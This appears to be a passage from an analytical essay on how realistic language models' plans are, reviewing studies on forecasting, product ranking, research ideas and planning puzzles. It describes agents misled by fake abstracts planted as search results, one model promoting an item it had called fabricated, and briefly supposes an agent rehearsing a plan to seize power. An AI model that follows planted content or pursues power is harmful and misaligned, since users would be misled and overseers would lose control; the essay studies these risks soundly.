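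The economic forecasts were less successful. Both models declined every direct request for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. In stories, the results depended on who was speaking. When an unnamed economist gave a lecture, the range of GPT-4's answers included the actual inflation rate in only four months. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, the range for unemployment included the actual rate in every month. The inflation figures in the Powell stories were closer to consumers' expectations in a survey than to the actual rates. Adding the relevant fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine made GPT-4's forecasts worse, so more real-world detail in a prompt does not always make the answer more realistic.

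Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment in May 2024, when GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and included the winners. The model still named the Best Picture winner, *CODA*, in only 2% of trials when prompted directly, but in every story. This is better evidence than the original forecasts that a model's fiction can draw on real-world knowledge, because the fact was clearly available to the model. However, the direct prompt was a little misleading. It was worded as if the ceremony had not yet taken place, with a request for the film "most likely" to win given the buzz around the nominees.

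The advantage of stories did not last. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested a dozen later models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, and found that they forecast better when asked directly. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ that a model gives an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

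$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. With story prompts, scores ranged from 0.184 for GPT-4.1 to 0.305 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini would have done better by answering 50% every time. The earlier result may have reflected the reluctance of 2023's assistants more than any general benefit of stories for forecasting.

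### Ingredients that don't exist

A model that can identify an unworkable step when asked might still put it in a plan. Something similar happens when models rank products. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from four companies to rank lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, job adverts or holiday rentals for a user. One item's description truthfully said it was free of something that doesn't exist, such as "Desert Bloom Hydra-Extract". The researchers also gave the models a fake research abstract, often as a search result, that linked the invented thing to serious harm.

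When explaining their rankings, most models wrote as though the invented thing were real and usually gave its absence as a reason to move the item up. The two GPT-5.4 models instead mostly ignored the claim, and when they mentioned it, they tended to count it against the item. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the easiest to influence through search results.

The researchers then asked the models directly whether the invented thing was real. Most models called it fake in 62% to 95% of trials after seeing only the product claim, and most did so almost every time after also seeing the abstract. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, failing to identify it as fake in 68% of trials with the abstract. Every model except Grok called the abstract itself fake at least 98% of the time. But when the abstract appeared as a search result during ranking, the models identified the material as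 manipulation in their explanations in only about 2% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 6% to 10%, but in one case it called the abstract fabricated and promoted the item anyway.

This resembles the earlier finding that models separate real from invented things much more sharply when asked directly than in their activations on ordinary statements. Here the gap affects a decision made for a user. Giving the models more time to reason had little effect on most of them, so longer reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to check whether a thing exists.

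However, the direct answers may overstate what the models know. Davidson and colleagues had the models score real and invented names and measured how well the scores separated them. The separation was almost perfect for long-established things such as retinol, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.71 for real things that became public after the models' training, where 0.5 is chance. A model asked whether something is real may therefore doubt any unfamiliar name, including real ones.

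A model that is unsure whether a danger is real might also sensibly favour the item that avoids it, since the user loses little if the danger is imaginary. Most of the models' explanations treat the danger as established, so they don't read like this kind of caution. But explanations are imperfect evidence, since in about 30% of the cases where a model mentioned the invented thing, the item's rank did not change in the way the explanation implied.

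The product descriptions and the abstract in this experiment were all presented as non-fiction, so it isn't clear that asking the model to "be realistic" would have helped. The experiment also concerns whether a thing exists, which is a simpler question than whether a plan would work. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that a model could reject the "enhance" step when asked about it and still recommend it to an investigator.

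### Research ideas put into practice

Carrying out a plan is the surest way to find out whether it works, but it is expensive. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did it for 43 research ideas about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their chosen topics, without telling them where it came from. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 researchers reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored the same ideas on paper. All scores are out of 10:

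| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower on average, but this difference was not significant when each idea counted once. So the study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

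The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, many assumed that an idea would work. One wrote that "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed problems that had been there all along, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods. Scores from before the experiments were mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting once someone had tried them.

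Experts can therefore also mistake style for quality. If a realistic frame made plans more convincing but no better, experts could easily report an improvement.

Some of the AI ideas were also impractical. Several called for native speakers or cultural experts to rate large numbers of outputs, which the researchers carrying out the ideas could not afford. These researchers replaced human raters with automatic scoring in six AI ideas and in none of the human ones. The switch does not explain the main result, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out. Si and colleagues also dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

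Fiction probably didn't cause any of this, because Si and colleagues asked their system for real research projects, and fiction rarely describes new ways of prompting language models. The AI ideas fell short for ordinary reasons that also affect human proposals, though apparently less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas came from one field, so the size of the drop may be quite different for current models or other kinds of plan.

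### Feasibility scores for newer models

Later studies have rated the feasibility of plans from newer models, but without carrying them out. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) asked 24 models for research ideas in ten fields of science. Feasibility scores were low for all of them, from about 14 to 23 on a scale that goes up to 100. These four models illustrate the pattern:

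| Model | Novelty | Detail | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 71.2 | 78.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1 | 85.7 | 18.9 |

The scores appear to reflect how the ideas compared with those in the original scientific papers, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that a plan has a 20% chance of working. Strangely, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored higher than GPT-5.2-Pro. Either feasibility hardly improves as models become more capable, or modest ideas score higher because they are easier to carry out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since Qwen3-8B's ideas were also much less novel.

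GPT-5 got the highest score for detail but one of the lower scores for feasibility, so its plans must have left out details that someone would need to carry them out. Typical plans named a data set without explaining how to get it, or described a training procedure without its settings or the computing power it would take. Others listed components but not how to connect them. A plan to find a car could have the same fault if it included the step "cross-reference regional camera data" without specifying who holds the data or how to request it.

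Human experts rated plans somewhat more favorably in a much smaller study. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts each rated five proposals from systems that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average was 2.80 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.57 for novelty. The experts considered a plan feasible if a PhD-level researcher could realistically complete it in one or two months. A sound plan for a two-year project would therefore score badly, so the feasibility score partly measures ambition. Thirty ratings are too few to show which system wrote the most feasible plans. Novelty and feasibility had a weak positive correlation (0.23), so the experts did not generally regard original ideas as unworkable.

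Both studies show that plans requested in earnest can still score low on feasibility. Neither included prompts that asked for a story, so they don't show whether such prompts would have led to even lower scores.

### Plans that break the rules

Models write plans that fail even for puzzles, which contain almost no fiction. The latest version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tests plans that eight models wrote between June and September 2026. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, delivering packages, operating lifts or directing satellites. Each puzzle comes with a complete set of rules, so a program can check every step.

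Of the plans that failed, 58.3% broke a rule at the first step, which Armony and colleagues interpret as a failure to keep track of how the situation changes. But nothing has changed yet at the first step, so these models more likely misread the starting situation or never checked whether the step was allowed. Losing track may explain more of the later failures. The overall figures call for some caution because four of the eight models were small open ones, and the researchers had to exclude about a third of the expected 16,000 plans because they were missing, unreadable or unfinished when time ran out.

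The wording of the prompt made a large difference. These are the averages across all eight models for the satellite puzzles, in which the planner has to point instruments and take images:

| Prompt | Every step allowed | Goal reached without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, no example | 51% | 3% |
| Ordinary language, one worked example | 44% | 10% |
| Ordinary language, tracking the situation after each step | 96% | 17% |
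| Formal planning language, one worked example | 65% | 57% |

Tracking the situation nearly eliminated forbidden steps, but most of the plans still did not reach the goal. Using the formal language led to more forbidden steps, but far more of the plans reached the goal. GPT-6 Sol's satellite plans had no forbidden steps 97% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 4.8, but each model solved 39% of the puzzles. As in Emami and colleagues' experiment with Blocksworld, a plan can consist entirely of possible steps and still not reach the goal.

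A realistic frame might work in a similar way. Telling a model to "make sure every step would be possible in real life" could lead it to check steps it otherwise wouldn't. This could remove the "enhance" step without necessarily making the plan more likely to find the car.

These results also make it hard to blame fiction for a failed plan. Suppose a model's plans for finding a car fail 60% of the time, and a realistic frame doesn't change that rate. Perhaps the frame failed to remove the film tricks, or perhaps there were hardly any to remove, and most plans failed because they left out details or ignored a deadline. The failure rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to find the step at which each plan failed and check whether that step is common in stories and rare in manuals.

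### Trying a step and seeing it fail

So far, the models have mostly written a plan and stopped. An agent can also carry out a step with a tool, such as a web browser or a program it has written, then read the result and change its plan. It can therefore discard a step that fails even if it hasn't identified the step as coming from a film.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent keeps proposing ways to do something until one works, and each has a chance $q$ of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

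$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 75% of plans written with no frame used fiction-derived mechanics, compared with 62% of those written with the weaker realistic frame. For simplicity, we can assume that these mechanics always fail and everything else works.

| Attempts | Success with no frame | Success with a realistic frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% |
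| 10 | 94% | 99% |

The frame makes a big difference to a single attempt but matters little after ten. Feedback also stops small risks from adding up. The twenty-step plan described earlier had a 36% chance of working. That chance would rise to about 95% if the agent noticed each failed step and could try one equally good alternative.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that strongly associates blurred images with "enhance" may try five image programs in a row before looking for another camera. A realistic frame could still help by getting the agent to try a different kind of solution sooner, especially when each attempt costs money or alerts someone.

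Agents already work like this in research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which surveys developments up to June 2026, describes one system, ARIS, that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that the results did not support, and raised its draft paper's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. Another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. These examples show that agents can complete long sequences of experiments and writing. They are weaker evidence of quality, since Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be too lenient. The survey finds AI most capable on well-structured tasks that something outside the model can check.

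Whenever a model's plan failed on one of Armony and colleagues' puzzles, they had a conventional planning program take over from the last useful point and finish it. The completed plans always worked because the program follows the rules exactly. In about 60% of cases, the model had made no useful progress, and the program had to solve the puzzle from the beginning. They did this to measure the models' plans and don't propose it as a way of planning. But someone who saw only the finished plans could easily have credited the model with the program's work.

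Feedback helps an agent only if it shows that a step has failed. If a license plate is too blurred to recover, image software may still return a sharp picture of the wrong characters, and a search for those characters may even find a real car. The agent would see two successful steps. To catch the mistake, it could take a plate whose characters it already knows, blur it to the same degree, and run the picture through the same software. Kong and colleagues describe a similar problem in research, where a program can run without errors but carry out the wrong algorithm.

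A web search is weaker feedback than a trial because it returns what people have written. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the models most easily influenced by search results were also among the most likely to look up the invented ingredient. Someone could therefore have misled these models by planting fake pages for them to find when they checked. A search for "enhance blurred plate" could return advertisements for software as well as warnings about it.

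Simulations have a related weakness. One that calculates how light reaches a camera sensor would show that the "enhance" step fails. But if another language model simulates the world by describing what happens next, it may let the step succeed, because the step usually works in films. An agent that practised in that simulation could become more confident that the step works in reality.

Some plans include steps that can't be refined by trial and error. An agent that wanted to seize power could rehearse parts of its plan, such as writing software or persuading individual people. Feedback on those parts would tend to remove tactics that work only in films, however the task was framed. But the agent could not rehearse how an army or a government would respond to the real attempt, so for those steps it would have to rely on what it had learned from history, news and fiction.
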